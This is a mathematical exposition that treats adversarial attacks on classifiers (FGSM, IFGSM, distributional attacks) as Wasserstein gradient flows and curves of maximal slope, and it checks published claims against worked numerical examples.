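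$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dt}=\int \nabla\frac{\delta\mathcal{E}}{\delta\mu}\cdot v\;d\mu.$$

The $W_2$ distance measures the speed of the whole distribution by the root mean square of $v$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, among all velocity fields with the same root-mean-square speed, the energy falls fastest when $v$ points along $-\nabla\frac{\delta\mathcal{E}}{\delta\mu}$ everywhere, with lengths in proportion. The gradient flow takes $v$ equal to that vector:

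$$v=-\nabla\frac{\delta\mathcal{E}}{\delta\mu}=\nabla\ell.$$

It remains to turn the velocity of the mass into an equation for the distribution. Take any smooth function $f$ that vanishes far away. As the mass moves, the average of $f$ changes at the rate $\int\nabla f\cdot v\,d\mu_t$, and integration by parts turns this into $-\int f\,\mathrm{div}(v\mu_t)$. Since this holds for every such $f$, the distribution satisfies the continuity equation

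$$\frac{\partial\mu_t}{\partial t}+\mathrm{div}(\mu_t\nabla\ell)=0.$$

A finite dataset has no density to differentiate, so here the equation means only that the average of each of these functions $f$ over the data changes at the right rate.

Describing an attack by a velocity field loses almost no generality, because for $p>1$, every absolutely continuous path of distributions in the $W_p$ distance solves a continuity equation for some velocity field (Santambrogio, 2016, *{Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein} Gradient Flows*).

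Along the flow, the expected loss rises at rate $\int\|\nabla\ell\|^2d\mu_t$, and the distribution moves at speed $(\int\|\nabla\ell\|^2d\mu_t)^{1/2}$. Their ratio, the loss gained per unit of distance travelled, is the root-mean-square gradient.

### Trading energy against distance

The flow also has a definition that does not mention velocities. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1999), in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, wanted to give a precise meaning to steepest descent in the Wasserstein distance, and did so by working in discrete time. Their scheme chooses each new distribution by weighing its energy against its squared distance from the previous one:

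$$\mu_{k+1}\in\arg\min_\mu\Big\{\mathcal{E}(\mu)+\frac{1}{2\tau}W_2^2(\mu,\mu_k)\Big\}.$$

For the attacker, reversing all the signs gives the ascent form, which Zheng and colleagues use:

$$\mu_{k+1}\in\arg\max_\mu\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\ell]-\frac{1}{2\tau}W_2^2(\mu,\mu_k)\Big\}.$$

The step size $\tau$ represents the time that passes in each step. A small $\tau$ penalizes distance heavily, so the distribution moves only a little at a time.

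The velocity comes out of the optimality condition. Let $\varphi$ be the first variation of $\frac12W_2^2(\mu,\mu_k)$ with respect to $\mu$. At the minimum, no small rearrangement of mass can lower the total, so $\frac{\delta\mathcal{E}}{\delta\mu}+\varphi/\tau$ must be constant. Optimal transport theory links $\varphi$ to the map $T$ that carries the new distribution back to the old one at least cost, through $T(x)=x-\nabla\varphi(x)$. Taking the gradient of the constant sum then gives

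$$\frac{x-T(x)}{\tau}=-\nabla\frac{\delta\mathcal{E}}{\delta\mu}(x).$$

The left side is the distance that the mass now at $x$ has just travelled, divided by the time step. For the expected loss, each input therefore moves by

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\tau\,\nabla\ell(x_{k+1}).$$

This step is implicit because it uses the gradient at the destination. An attacker would more naturally program the explicit step $x_{k+1}=x_k+\tau\nabla\ell(x_k)$, which is ordinary gradient ascent. Santambrogio points out that the implicit scheme always lowers the energy, while the explicit one may not. Liang (2022) notes in *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* that as the step size shrinks, the displacement in the implicit step divided by the step size tends to the gradient at the starting point, so both schemes approach the same flow.

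The guarantees that Jordan and colleagues proved do not automatically apply to attacks. They studied a potential energy plus an entropy term, and showed that each step has exactly one solution and that the steps converge to the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes particles drifting and diffusing at random. Their proof of uniqueness relies on the strict convexity of the entropy, and they assume that the potential is never negative. An attack that maximizes only the expected loss has no entropy term, and its potential is the negative of the loss, which has no lower bound for cross-entropy. For the loss $x^2/2$ on the whole line, a step exists only if $\tau<1$. With a larger $\tau$, the loss grows faster than the penalty and the attacker would send the mass to infinity.

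Santambrogio shows that, for a single point, replacing the squared distance in the penalty with another power of the distance keeps the direction of the gradient but changes the speed, and that large exponents lead towards flows with bounded speed, the kind behind sign-gradient attacks.

### Each input moves alone

Since the first variation of the expected loss is $-\ell$ whatever the distribution, the velocity at a point does not depend on where the rest of the mass is. A particle, meaning one sample in a set that stands for the distribution, obeys

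$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\nabla_x\ell(h(x),y),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=0.$$

A flow on 10,000 images is 10,000 separate gradient ascents that share only a stopping time, which depends on how far the whole set has moved. The images would interact if the energy contained a term such as the entropy, whose first variation depends on the distribution.

The flow still divides the budget unevenly, because gradients differ in length. In the logistic regression model from the FGSM example, with weights $(2,-3,1)$, the cross-entropy gradient has length $3.74$ times the probability of the wrong label. An input with a score of 0.7 in favour of the correct label therefore starts to move at speed 1.24. The initial speed is only 0.003 for an input with a score of 7 in favour of the correct label, and 3.74 for one with a score of 7 in favour of the wrong label. FGSM would shift every coordinate of all three inputs by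 the same amount. The flow uses most of the budget on the input that the model already gets wrong, which makes sense if the goal is a high expected loss but is wasteful if the goal is a high error rate.

With several labels, each class has its own flow. Let $\nu(y)$ be the share of the data with label $y$ and $\mu_{y,t}$ the distribution of inputs with that label at time $t$. Since an infinite transport cost prevents any change of label, the shares stay constant and

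$$\frac{\partial\mu_{y,t}}{\partial t}+\mathrm{div}\big(\mu_{y,t}\,\nabla_x\ell(h(x),y)\big)=0\quad\text{for each }y.$$

Weigand and colleagues write the flow label by label in this way, although the equation they print has the opposite sign in front of the divergence, which would carry the mass towards lower loss. The classes draw on a common budget, since

$$W_2^2(\mu_0,\mu_t)=\sum_y\nu(y)\,W_2^2(\mu_{y,0},\mu_{y,t}).$$

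If 60% of the images are dogs that have moved a $W_2$ distance of 0.1 and 40% are cats that have moved 0.3, the total distance is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.01+0.4\times0.09}\approx0.205$.

Liang instead keeps the probability of each label given the input fixed, so an input that moves takes on the label probabilities of its new position. The velocity is the gradient of the loss averaged over those labels. This prevents an image of a cat from keeping its old label after it changes into a convincing image of a dog, but it requires knowing how labels depend on inputs everywhere the flow might move them.

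### A Gaussian example

Suppose the data follow the standard normal distribution $N(0,1)$ and the loss is $x^2/2$. The gradient is $x$, so each particle follows $dx/dt=x$ and reaches $x(t)=e^t x(0)$ at time $t$. The flow stretches the data away from zero, and the distribution becomes $N(0,e^{2t})$.

At the start, the continuity equation gives $\partial\rho/\partial t=(x^2-1)\rho$ for the density $\rho$. The density decreases where $|x|<1$ and increases where $|x|>1$. A particle at zero has no velocity and stays there, but the density around it drops because nearby particles move away.

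To find the stopping time, one needs the $W_2$ distance from the original data. On a line, Santambrogio notes, an increasing map is always an optimal way to transport mass. Multiplication by $e^t$ is increasing, so the distance is the root mean square of the displacement $(e^t-1)x$. Since $x$ has variance 1, that is $e^t-1$. The flow exhausts a budget of 0.1 when $e^t=1.1$, at $t=\ln1.1\approx0.095$. The expected loss has then risen from 0.5 to

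$$\tfrac12\times1.1^2=0.605.$$

Ten explicit steps over the same time multiply each input by 1.0995, and ten implicit steps multiply it by 1.1005, so even a coarse computation closely approximates the flow.

Now compare an attack that moves every input outward by exactly 0.1. This map is increasing as well, and it also costs a $W_2$ distance of 0.1. The average of $|x|$ under the standard normal distribution is about 0.798, so the expected loss becomes

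$$\tfrac12\big(1+2\times0.1\times0.798+0.01\big)\approx0.585.$$

This is the best pointwise attack with a budget of 0.1. It raises the average loss by 0.085, while the flow raises it by 0.105. The flow does better because it moves inputs farther where the loss is steeper, and the same distance adds more loss there. For example, it moves an input at 2 by 0.2 and an input at 0.5 by only 0.05. However, the flow doesn't limit how far an individual input can move. The normal distribution has unbounded tails, so the $W_\infty$ distance between the original and adversarial distributions is infinite.

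### Testing the claim that a stopped flow is the worst distribution

Zheng and colleagues state a theorem that the ascent flow, stopped at a particular time, gives the distribution with the highest energy within a given $W_2$ distance (the budget) of the data. The energy is the quantity the attacker wants to raise. Their paper includes no proof. They define the stopping time as the infimum of the times at which the distance is below the budget. Since the distance starts at zero, that infimum is time zero, and a literal reading leaves the data unchanged. The sensible reading is that the flow stops when the distance first reaches the budget. Weigand and colleagues more cautiously describe the stopped flow only as an approximation to a maximiser.

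The claim is true in the one-dimensional example. The inputs start with a root-mean-square size of 1, which is their $W_2$ distance from a point mass at zero. By the triangle inequality, an attack with a budget of 0.1 can increase this distance to at most 1.1, so no attack can raise the expected loss above 0.605.

The claim also holds for a linear loss. In *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026) solve the penalised problem for a two-dimensional normal distribution, with the first coordinate as the loss. The best attack shifts every sample by the same amount along that coordinate. The flow does the same because the loss has the same gradient everywhere.

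A second coordinate with a different curvature is enough to break it. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal variables, with the loss

$$\ell(x)=\tfrac12\big(x_1^2+0.5\,x_2^2\big),$$

so that the expected loss starts at 0.75. Write $a_1=1$ and $a_2=0.5$ for the two curvatures. The flow solves $dx_i/dt=a_ix_i$ and multiplies the coordinates by $e^{t}$ and $e^{t/2}$. Such a map is the gradient of a convex function, which makes it an optimal transport. The squared distance is therefore $(e^t-1)^2+(e^{t/2}-1)^2$, which reaches $0.5^2$ at $t\approx0.375$.

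The exact maximiser comes from the duality formula. With the penalty written as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|x'-x\|^2$, which makes $\lambda$ twice the multiplier used earlier, the attacker maximises $\frac12a_ix_i'^2-\frac\lambda2(x_i'-x_i)^2$ in each coordinate. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x_i'=\Big(1+\frac{a_i}{\lambda-a_i}\Big)x_i=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-a_i}\,x_i.$$

For $\lambda>1$ this is the unique maximum, and $\lambda\approx3.159$ uses a budget of exactly 0.5. For comparison, the table includes one explicit gradient step with its length chosen to use the same budget:

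| Attack with $W_2$ budget 0.5 | Factor for $x_1$ | Factor for $x_2$ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explicit gradient step | 1.4472 | 1.2236 | 1.4215 |
| Stopped flow | 1.4554 | 1.2064 | 1.4230 |
| Exact maximiser | 1.4633 | 1.1881 | 1.4235 |

The flow falls short by only about 0.0005, but no choice of budget makes the two agree. Agreement would require both $e^t=\lambda/(\lambda-1)$ and $e^{t/2}=\lambda/(\lambda-0.5)$. Squaring the second equation and comparing it with the first gives $(\lambda-0.5)^2=\lambda(\lambda-1)$, which is impossible because the left side is always larger by 0.25. This argument does not depend on the variances of the data, so it also covers the case that Zheng and colleagues assume, in which the data have a density proportional to $e^{-\ell}$ and $x_2$ has variance 2.

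The three attacks differ in which gradients they use. An explicit step moves each input along the gradient at its starting point. The flow adds up the gradients along its path. The exact maximiser satisfies $x'-x=\nabla\ell(x')/\lambda$, so its displacement is parallel to the gradient at the destination. In the example, the gradient along the steeper coordinate, $x_1$, grows relative to the gradient along $x_2$ as the inputs move outward. By then, the flow has already used part of its budget on $x_2$. The maximiser can use more of the budget on $x_1$ from the start, because the budget limits the distance from the original data and not the route.

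In the language of the time-stepping scheme, the exact maximiser is one large implicit step of size $\tau=1/\lambda$ and the flow is the limit of many small ones. Halmos and Hanin (2025), in *Implicit Bias of the JKO Scheme*, calculated how far the scheme departs from the flow, under smoothness assumptions. The two agree to first order in the step size. To second order, the scheme follows the gradient flow of a modified energy, which for a potential energy means replacing $V$ by $V-\frac{\tau}{4}\|\nabla V\|^2$. With $V=-\ell$, the penalised attacker in effect climbs

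$$\ell+\frac{\tau}{4}\|\nabla\ell\|^2,$$

which adds a pull towards regions where the loss is steep. In the example $\tau$ is 0.317. Running the plain flow for that long multiplies $x_1$ by 1.372, the corrected flow gives 1.443, and the exact factor is 1.463.

For a smooth loss, what survives of the theorem is a statement about small budgets. The stopped flow and the exact maximiser both raise the expected loss by

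$$\varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu\|\nabla\ell\|^2\big)^{1/2}$$

plus terms of order $\varepsilon^2$, provided the root-mean-square gradient is not zero. Their displacements differ by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$, and because the maximiser sits at the top of a smooth hill, the loss given up is only of order $\varepsilon^3$. In the two-coordinate example, halving the budget to 0.25 shrinks the gap to about 0.00007, roughly an eighth. At a budget of 2 the gap is 0.022, on a gain of more than 4. A quadratic loss is a mild test, however, since it has no separate hills for the flow to choose between.

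### Losses with several peaks

Neural networks produce losses that are not concave in the input, so the flow can miss the worst distribution by a wide margin. Suppose all the data sit at 0 on a line, and the loss rises to a peak of 1 at 0.1, falls, and rises again to a peak of 3 at 0.4. With a budget of 0.5, the worst distribution puts all the data at 0.4. The flow moves the data towards 0.1 and never past it. This uses at most 0.1 of the budget, so the stopping time in the theorem does not exist.

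A zero gradient can stop the flow from moving the data. If all the data sit at 0 and the loss is $x^2/2$, the flow never moves them, although a shift of 0.1 in either direction would raise the loss. The problem is worse for the error rate, which is constant on each side of the decision boundary and so has zero gradient almost everywhere. In the earlier example with two inputs and one budget, a flow on the error rate would not raise it, however large the budget. A flow therefore needs a smooth substitute such as the cross-entropy, but the distribution that maximises the substitute may not maximise the number of errors.

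With a smooth velocity field, particles that start at the same point with the same label follow the same path, so the flow also cannot split them. Such a flow therefore cannot produce the worst $W_2$ distribution in the two-input example, which moved 28% of the far input's mass across the boundary and left the rest in place.

Solving the penalised problem directly avoids some of these failures, but the main difficulty remains because each input is guaranteed to have a single best destination only when the penalty is high. In *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) use a method that works for any penalty, alternating gradient steps on the model and on the transport map. Under suitable conditions, it provably approaches a stationary point, where the gradients are zero, but this point may not be the global worst case.

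For a fixed model, the continuous version of their step on the transport map is a flow that keeps each particle tied to its original position $x$:

$$\frac{dx'}{dt}=\nabla\ell(x')-\lambda(x'-x).$$

Under the penalised flow, a particle stops where $x'-x=\nabla\ell(x')/\lambda$, which is the condition for the penalised maximiser. In the two-coordinate Gaussian example, with $\lambda\approx3.159$, the flow converges to the true worst distribution instead of passing close to it. The attacker has to find the right $\lambda$ instead of choosing a stopping time, and a particle can still settle on the wrong peak if the loss has several. *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes a variant for a robust problem with an added entropy term, which uses a Wasserstein gradient flow to draw a random perturbed input for each original one.

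## Why are sign-gradient attacks discretised gradient flows?

A sign-gradient attack approximates a flow with a speed limit. Each step moves the input a fixed distance in the max norm, in the direction that raises the loss fastest to first order. If the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough, the path stays close to a curve along which the input moves at speed at most one and the loss rises as fast as that limit allows. The $W_2$ flow has no speed limit, and its explicit steps are ordinary gradient steps.

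Weigand and colleagues develop the theory for one input and then extend it to distributions. For one input with a fixed label, the energy is $\mathcal{E}(x)=-\ell(x)$, so an attack lowers the energy.

### A flow with a speed limit

The definition needs two quantities that depend only on distances. The metric derivative of a curve $u$ is its speed,

$$|u'|(t)=\lim_{s\to t}\frac{d(u(s),u(t))}{|s-t|}.$$

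The metric slope of the energy is the steepest descent available at a point, per unit of distance:

$$|\partial\mathcal{E}|(x)=\limsup_{z\to x}\frac{\max\{\mathcal{E}(x)-\mathcal{E}(z),\,0\}}{d(x,z)}.$$

It is zero at a local minimum. For a differentiable energy on $\mathbb{R}^d$, it equals the dual norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives when distance is measured in the max norm.

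A smooth energy cannot fall faster than speed times slope. Young's inequality bounds that product, so for any exponents with $1/p+1/q=1$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathcal{E}(u(t))\;\ge\;-|u'|\,|\partial\mathcal{E}|\;\ge\;-\frac1p|u'|^p-\frac1q|\partial\mathcal{E}|^q.$$

A $p$-curve of maximal slope is a curve for which the left side is also at most the right side, so both inequalities become equalities. The first equality means the curve moves in a steepest direction. The second fixes the speed at $|u'|=|\partial\mathcal{E}|^{1/(p-1)}$. For $p=2$, the speed equals the slope, and the curve is an ordinary gradient flow.

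As $p$ grows, the exponent $1/(p-1)$ tends to zero, and the speed tends to one wherever the slope is positive. In the inequality, $\frac1p|u'|^p$ tends to zero if the speed is at most one and to infinity if it is greater, while $q$ tends to 1. This leaves the two conditions by which Weigand, Roith and Burger define an $\infty$-curve of maximal slope:

$$|u'|(t)\le1,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\mathcal{E}(u(t))\le-|\partial\mathcal{E}|(u(t))\qquad\text{for almost every }t.$$

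A slower curve could not lower the energy at the required rate, so the speed is exactly one until the slope reaches zero. For a smooth loss and the max norm, integrating the second condition shows that by time $t$ the loss has increased by $\int_0^t\|\nabla\ell(u(s))\|_1\,ds$.

For the energy $x^2/2$ on a line, the slope at $x$ is $|x|$, so a $p$-curve starting from $x=1$ solves $u'=-u^{1/(p-1)}$ until it reaches zero.

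| Exponent $p$ | Position at $t=0.5$ | Time at which the curve reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.607 | never |
| 3 | 0.563 | 2 |
| 11 | 0.515 | 1.11 |
| $\infty$ | 0.500 | 1 |

The $\infty$-curve is $u(t)=1-t$ up to $t=1$, and then it stays at 0. Until then, its energy $\frac12(1-t)^2$ falls at the rate $1-t$, which equals the slope. The 2-curve slows down as the slope shrinks and never reaches the minimum, whereas the $\infty$-curve moves at constant speed until it gets there.

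One large FGSM step can overshoot the minimum. With a budget of 2.5, it moves the input from 1 to $-1.5$ and raises the energy from 0.5 to 1.125, whereas the flow, run for time 2.5, is at 0. Smaller steps reduce the overshoot without removing it. With steps of 0.4, IFGSM moves from 1 to 0.6, 0.2, $-0.2$ and 0.2, and then keeps alternating between the last two points. Once the iterates come within one step of the minimum, they stay within one step of it, so the overshoot shrinks to zero with the step size.

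### Which way the input moves

The two conditions also determine the direction. In a normed space with a differentiable energy, the chain rule gives $\frac{d}{dt}\mathcal{E}(u)=\nabla\mathcal{E}(u)\cdot u'$. By the definition of the dual norm, a velocity of length at most one cannot make this lower than $-\|\nabla\mathcal{E}(u)\|_*$. The second condition demands that value, so the velocity has to be one that attains it:

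$$u'(t)\in\arg\max_{\|v\|\le1}\;\nabla\ell(u(t))\cdot v.$$

This is a differential inclusion because several velocities may attain the maximum at a given point and the curve may take any of them, whereas a differential equation specifies only one.

### A sequence of small attacks

The $W_2$ flow arose from steps that trade energy against squared distance. The corresponding scheme for a $p$-curve, for a single point, is

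$$x^{k+1}\in\arg\min_x\Big\{\mathcal{E}(x)+\frac{1}{p\,\tau^{p-1}}\,d(x,x^k)^p\Big\}.$$

The penalty equals $\frac{\tau}{p}\big(d(x,x^k)/\tau\big)^p$. As $p$ tends to infinity, it disappears for moves of at most $\tau$ and becomes infinite for longer ones. The limit is the minimising movement scheme for $p=\infty$:

$$x^{k+1}\in\arg\min_x\big\{\mathcal{E}(x):d(x,x^k)\le\tau\big\}.$$

Each step solves the pointwise attack problem with a small budget $\tau$, centred on the current point instead of the original input. In the example with steps of 0.4, the scheme visits 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and does not overshoot. It can account for a nearby boundary or minimum, which a gradient step cannot do because it uses only the gradient at the current point.

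With $\tau=\varepsilon$, a single step solves the whole attack problem, but many small steps can end at the lower of two peaks, as the $W_2$ flow did. Proving that an attack converges to this flow therefore does not show that the attack finds the worst input.

The flow's existence follows from the scheme. *A New Minimizing-Movements Scheme for Curves of Maximal Slope* (Stefanelli, 2022) notes that existence theories for such curves often rest on schemes of this kind. Each step here covers a distance of at most $\tau$ in time $\tau$, so the speed limit holds automatically. The energy condition follows from comparing two balls. Let $x_\tau$ be a lowest point within $\tau$ of $x$. The ball of radius $\tau+r$ around $x$ contains the ball of radius $r$ around $x_\tau$, so enlarging the radius from $\tau$ to $\tau+r$ lowers the minimum by at least as much as the best move of length $r$ from $x_\tau$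 would. For small $r$, that move lowers the energy by about $r$ times the slope at $x_\tau$.

Weigand and colleagues then let $\tau$ tend to zero and extract a convergent subsequence of paths. They show that in finite dimensions, at least one $\infty$-curve starts at every point of finite energy, provided the energy is continuous where it is finite and is the sum of a lower semicontinuous convex function and a continuously differentiable function.

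### Linearising the loss produces the sign

To make each step computable, replace the loss by its linear approximation at the current point, as in FGSM. The step becomes

$$x^{k+1}\in\arg\max_{\|x-x^k\|\le\tau}\Big\{\ell(x^k)+\nabla\ell(x^k)\cdot(x-x^k)\Big\}=x^k+\tau\,\arg\max_{\|v\|\le1}\nabla\ell(x^k)\cdot v.$$

This is the explicit Euler method for the differential inclusion: compute a permitted velocity at the current point and follow it for time $\tau$.

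Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, and let the $\ell^r$ norm measure distance, with $1/r+1/s=1$. For $1<r<\infty$, the best direction has coordinates

$$v_i=\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\Big(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_s}\Big)^{s-1}.$$

For the max norm, as in FGSM, the best $v_i$ is the sign of $g_i$. The step is then

$$x^{k+1}=x^k+\tau\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x^k)),$$

which is IFGSM before clipping. FGSM is a single Euler step with $\tau=\varepsilon$. (In their preprint, the statement of the general formula has the gradient of the energy in place of the gradient of the loss, which would make the attack lower the loss. The proof has the right sign.)

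Other norms turn the same gradient into different attacks. In the logistic regression example that introduced FGSM, the gradient was about $(-0.66, 1.00, -0.33)$. Steps of size 0.1 from there are:

| Norm | Step | Linear estimate of the rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm | $(-0.100,\;0.100,\;-0.100)$ | 0.199 |
| Euclidean norm | $(-0.053,\;0.080,\;-0.027)$ | 0.124 |
| Sum of absolute values | $(0,\;0.100,\;0)$ | 0.100 |

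The Euclidean step is a normalised gradient step, and the last one changes only the coordinate with the largest partial derivative. The rises cannot be used to rank the attacks, because a budget of 0.1 allows far more change in the max norm than in the others.

In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe (2025) study the same family of methods in training. They treat gradient descent, sign gradient descent and coordinate descent as steepest descent with infinitesimal steps on a network's weights. They prove that, for a class of deep networks, an algorithm-dependent margin increases during training. The norm therefore affects which solution a method tends towards, as well as how fast it gets there.

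### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Suppose that the loss is continuously differentiable in the input and that its gradient is Lipschitz, so that for some constant $L$,

$$\|\nabla\ell(x)-\nabla\ell(z)\|_1\le L\,\|x-z\|_\infty.$$

Fix a total time $T$ and run IFGSM for $n$ steps of size $\tau_n=T/n$, with clipping to the max-norm box of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original input $x^0$. Weigand and colleagues prove that there is an $\infty$-curve of maximal slope $u$, starting at $x^0$, and a subsequence of step sizes along which

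$$\big\|x^{\lceil t/\tau_n\rceil}-u(t)\big\|\to0\qquad\text{for every }t\in[0,T].$$

The curve belongs to the energy that equals $-\ell$ inside the box and $+\infty$ outside it, so it too respects the budget.

The time $T$ can exceed $\varepsilon$. An attack with a budget of 8/255 that takes 20 steps of 2/255 runs for time 40/255, five times the budget, and may slide along the sides of the box for much of that time. If $T=\varepsilon$, the steps together are too short to leave the box, so clipping has no effect. In that case the theorem holds for every $\ell^r$ norm, with the matching normalised step.

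The Lipschitz condition bounds the linearisation error. Over a step of length at most $\tau$, the linear approximation differs from the true loss by at most $L\tau^2/2$. There are $T/\tau$ steps, so the errors in the energy inequality add up to a term of order $LT\tau$, which vanishes as $\tau \to 0$. The slopes of the true and linearised energies differ by at most $L\tau$ within a step, which also vanishes. The rest of the existence proof is unchanged.

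For a budget of 8/255 and four steps of 2/255, $LT\tau$ is about $0.00025L$. This may not be small, because $L$ measures a sum over all coordinates of the gradient relative to the largest change in any one coordinate of the input. For a twice differentiable loss on images with 3,072 coordinates, $L$ can be as large as the sum of the absolute values of more than nine million second derivatives. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not establish that the few steps of a practical attack stay near any flow.

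### Why clipping is harmless in the max norm

IFGSM takes a full step and then clips, while the theory uses the best point within both the step size and the budget. The proof requires these two operations to give the same point.

In the max norm they do. The points within $\tau$ of $x^k$ form a box, the points within $\varepsilon$ of $x^0$ form another, and two boxes with parallel sides intersect in a box. A linear function on a box splits into one problem per coordinate. If the partial derivative in coordinate $i$ is positive, the best value is the largest permitted one,

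$$\min\{x_i^k+\tau,\;x_i^0+\varepsilon\},$$

and that is what a full step followed by clipping produces. With $x^0=(0,0)$, a budget of 0.2 and a step of 0.1 from $(0.15,0)$ towards the upper right, the step reaches $(0.25,0.1)$ and clipping returns it to $(0.2,0.1)$. This is the upper right corner of the intersection.

The intersection of two discs is a lens, which has no such structure. Suppose the budget is the unit disc around the origin, the current point is $(1,0)$, the gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$ and the Euclidean step has length 0.5. The step reaches $(1.3,0.4)$, and projection brings it back to about $(0.956,0.294)$, only 0.30 from the current point. This raises the linearised loss by 0.209, whereas the best point in the lens, $(0.875,0.484)$, raises it by 0.312.

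Smaller steps do not remove this gap. At $(1,0)$, a projected Euclidean attack with tiny steps moves along the circle at speed 0.8, because the component of the unit gradient tangent to the circle has length 0.8. An $\infty$-curve of maximal slope moves at speed one. For a linear loss the two follow the same arc, but the curve reaches the maximum in finite time, whereas the projected attack slows down and approaches it without ever reaching it. Weigand and colleagues leave budgets in norms other than the max norm to a more refined analysis.

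Mixing norms can stop an attack from maximising the loss, and can even make it lower the loss. For example, an attack might use sign steps with a Euclidean budget, again the unit disc, on the loss $x_1+0.1x_2$. Both partial derivatives are positive, so the attack moves from the origin along the diagonal to $(0.707,0.707)$. Every further step points straight outward, and projection returns the attack to the same point. The loss there is 0.778, while the maximum on the disc is 1.005. If the attack starts from $(0.8,0.6)$ instead, a sign step of 0.1 followed by projection lowers the loss from 0.860 to 0.851. The attack keeps moving towards the diagonal however small the steps are.

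### Several curves from one starting point

The convergence theorem speaks of a subsequence because the flow may not be unique. Let the energy in the plane be $x_1$, with the max norm. Both

$$u(t)=(-t,0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad u(t)=(-t,-t)$$

start at the origin, have speed one and lower the energy at rate one, which is the slope. In fact the second coordinate can wander in any way, as long as its own speed stays at or below one. The max norm charges only for the fastest coordinate, so movement in the others is free.

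In an image, this freedom applies to pixels with a zero partial derivative. IFGSM uses the convention $\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$, so it does not change these pixels. However, a pixel with a partial derivative of $10^{-9}$ changes as fast as one with a partial derivative of 1.

The $\ell_1$ norm can also have more than one direction of steepest descent. With the energy $x_1+x_2$, the energy falls equally fast whether an input moves at full speed along one coordinate or divides that speed between the two. The Euclidean norm has a single steepest direction wherever the gradient is not zero.

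Where the gradient is zero, no choice of norm determines how the curve moves. If the loss is $x^2/2$ and the input starts at 0, the curve that stays at 0 satisfies both conditions. So do $u(t)=t$ and any curve that stays at 0 for a while and then leaves in either direction at speed one. IFGSM stays at 0 because the sign of a zero gradient is zero. The minimising movement scheme leaves at once because it compares losses across a whole ball. The two methods therefore converge to different curves, both of which satisfy the conditions.

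When the curve from a given starting point is unique, every subsequence has to approach it, and the whole sequence of IFGSM paths converges.

### Step sizes in practice, and ReLU networks

Weigand and colleagues tested how closely IFGSM agrees with the minimising movement scheme on a small problem. They drew 1,000 points from the two-moons dataset, a pair of interlocking crescents in the plane, and trained one network with ReLU activations and one with GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape. They ran both schemes from 50 starting points for each step size. Because each minimising movement step is a non-convex optimisation problem, they solved it with a gradient-free search using 30 particles.

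For each starting point they recorded the largest max-norm distance between the two paths, then averaged these distances. The average tended to zero for both networks as the steps shrank, and did so faster for GeLU. This is a consistency check, since the true curve was not available for comparison. Two schemes that approach the true curve must also approach each other, but they could also agree because they share an error. The inputs had only two coordinates, so the experiment gives little evidence about how small a step an image classifier would need.

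The theorem covers the GeLU network. It also allows sigmoid activations, the mean squared error, and the cross-entropy with a softmax layer. The derivative of ReLU, $\max\{0,z\}$, jumps from 0 to 1 at $z=0$. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and the gradient of its loss can jump between two inputs on either side of a boundary between pieces, however close the inputs are, so no constant $L$ exists for such a loss.

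To explain the slower ReLU result, the paper suggests that the minimising movement scheme may be the less accurate of the two. Its example is equivalent to the loss $x_2+\max\{x_1,0.1\}$, with the input starting at the origin. The gradient in $x_1$ is zero there, so a sign step moves only $x_2$. A minimising movement step longer than 0.1 can reach past the kink, where raising $x_1$ increases the loss, so it goes to the corner of its box. From then on both coordinates increase. The paper treats the path of the sign steps as the actual flow, but the diagonal path $(t,t)$ also meets both conditions, for the same reason as in the non-uniqueness example. The scheme therefore follows another curve of maximal slope and reaches a much higher loss.

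On other piecewise linear losses, IFGSM is the one that fails. Consider

$$\ell(x)=x_1-2|x_1-x_2|,$$

which two ReLU units can produce, since $|z|=\max\{0,z\}+\max\{0,-z\}$. The loss has a ridge along the diagonal and rises slowly as one follows the ridge upward. Below the ridge, where $x_1>x_2$, the gradient is $(-1,2)$ and the sign step is $(-\tau,+\tau)$. Above it the gradient is $(3,-2)$ and the sign step is $(+\tau,-\tau)$. Start at $(0.05,0)$ with a budget of 0.2 and steps of 0.02. The attack goes to $(0.03,0.02)$, crosses the ridge to $(0.01,0.04)$, returns to $(0.03,0.02)$ and repeats this for ever.

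The $\infty$-curve of maximal slope reaches the ridge at $(0.025,0.025)$, then climbs along it at speed one and reaches $(0.2,0.2)$ at time 0.2. The loss there is 0.2, the highest value in the box. As the steps shrink, IFGSM gets stuck closer and closer to $(0.025,0.025)$, with a loss of about 0.025. The minimising movement scheme does not get stuck, because its search over the small box finds higher points on the ridge.

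Replacing $|x_1-x_2|$ by $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+\delta^2}$ rounds off the ridge and restores convergence, but only for steps $\tau$ that are small compared with $\delta$. Both partial derivatives are now positive in a strip just below the diagonal, and an iterate that lands there climbs. A sign step towards the ridge changes $x_1-x_2$ by $2\tau$, and the strip covers a range of about $0.58\delta$ in $x_1-x_2$, so IFGSM is sure to land in it when $\tau<0.29\delta$. With longer steps it may jump over the strip in both directions, as it did with the sharp ridge.

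## How does a whole distribution follow the flow behind sign-gradient attacks?

A distribution follows the flow when almost every input in it moves at a speed of at most one and its loss rises as fast as that limit allows. Weigand and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to steepest descent for the whole distribution, with distance measured by $W_\infty$. Inputs that start at the same point may take different steepest paths, so mass concentrated at one point can split.

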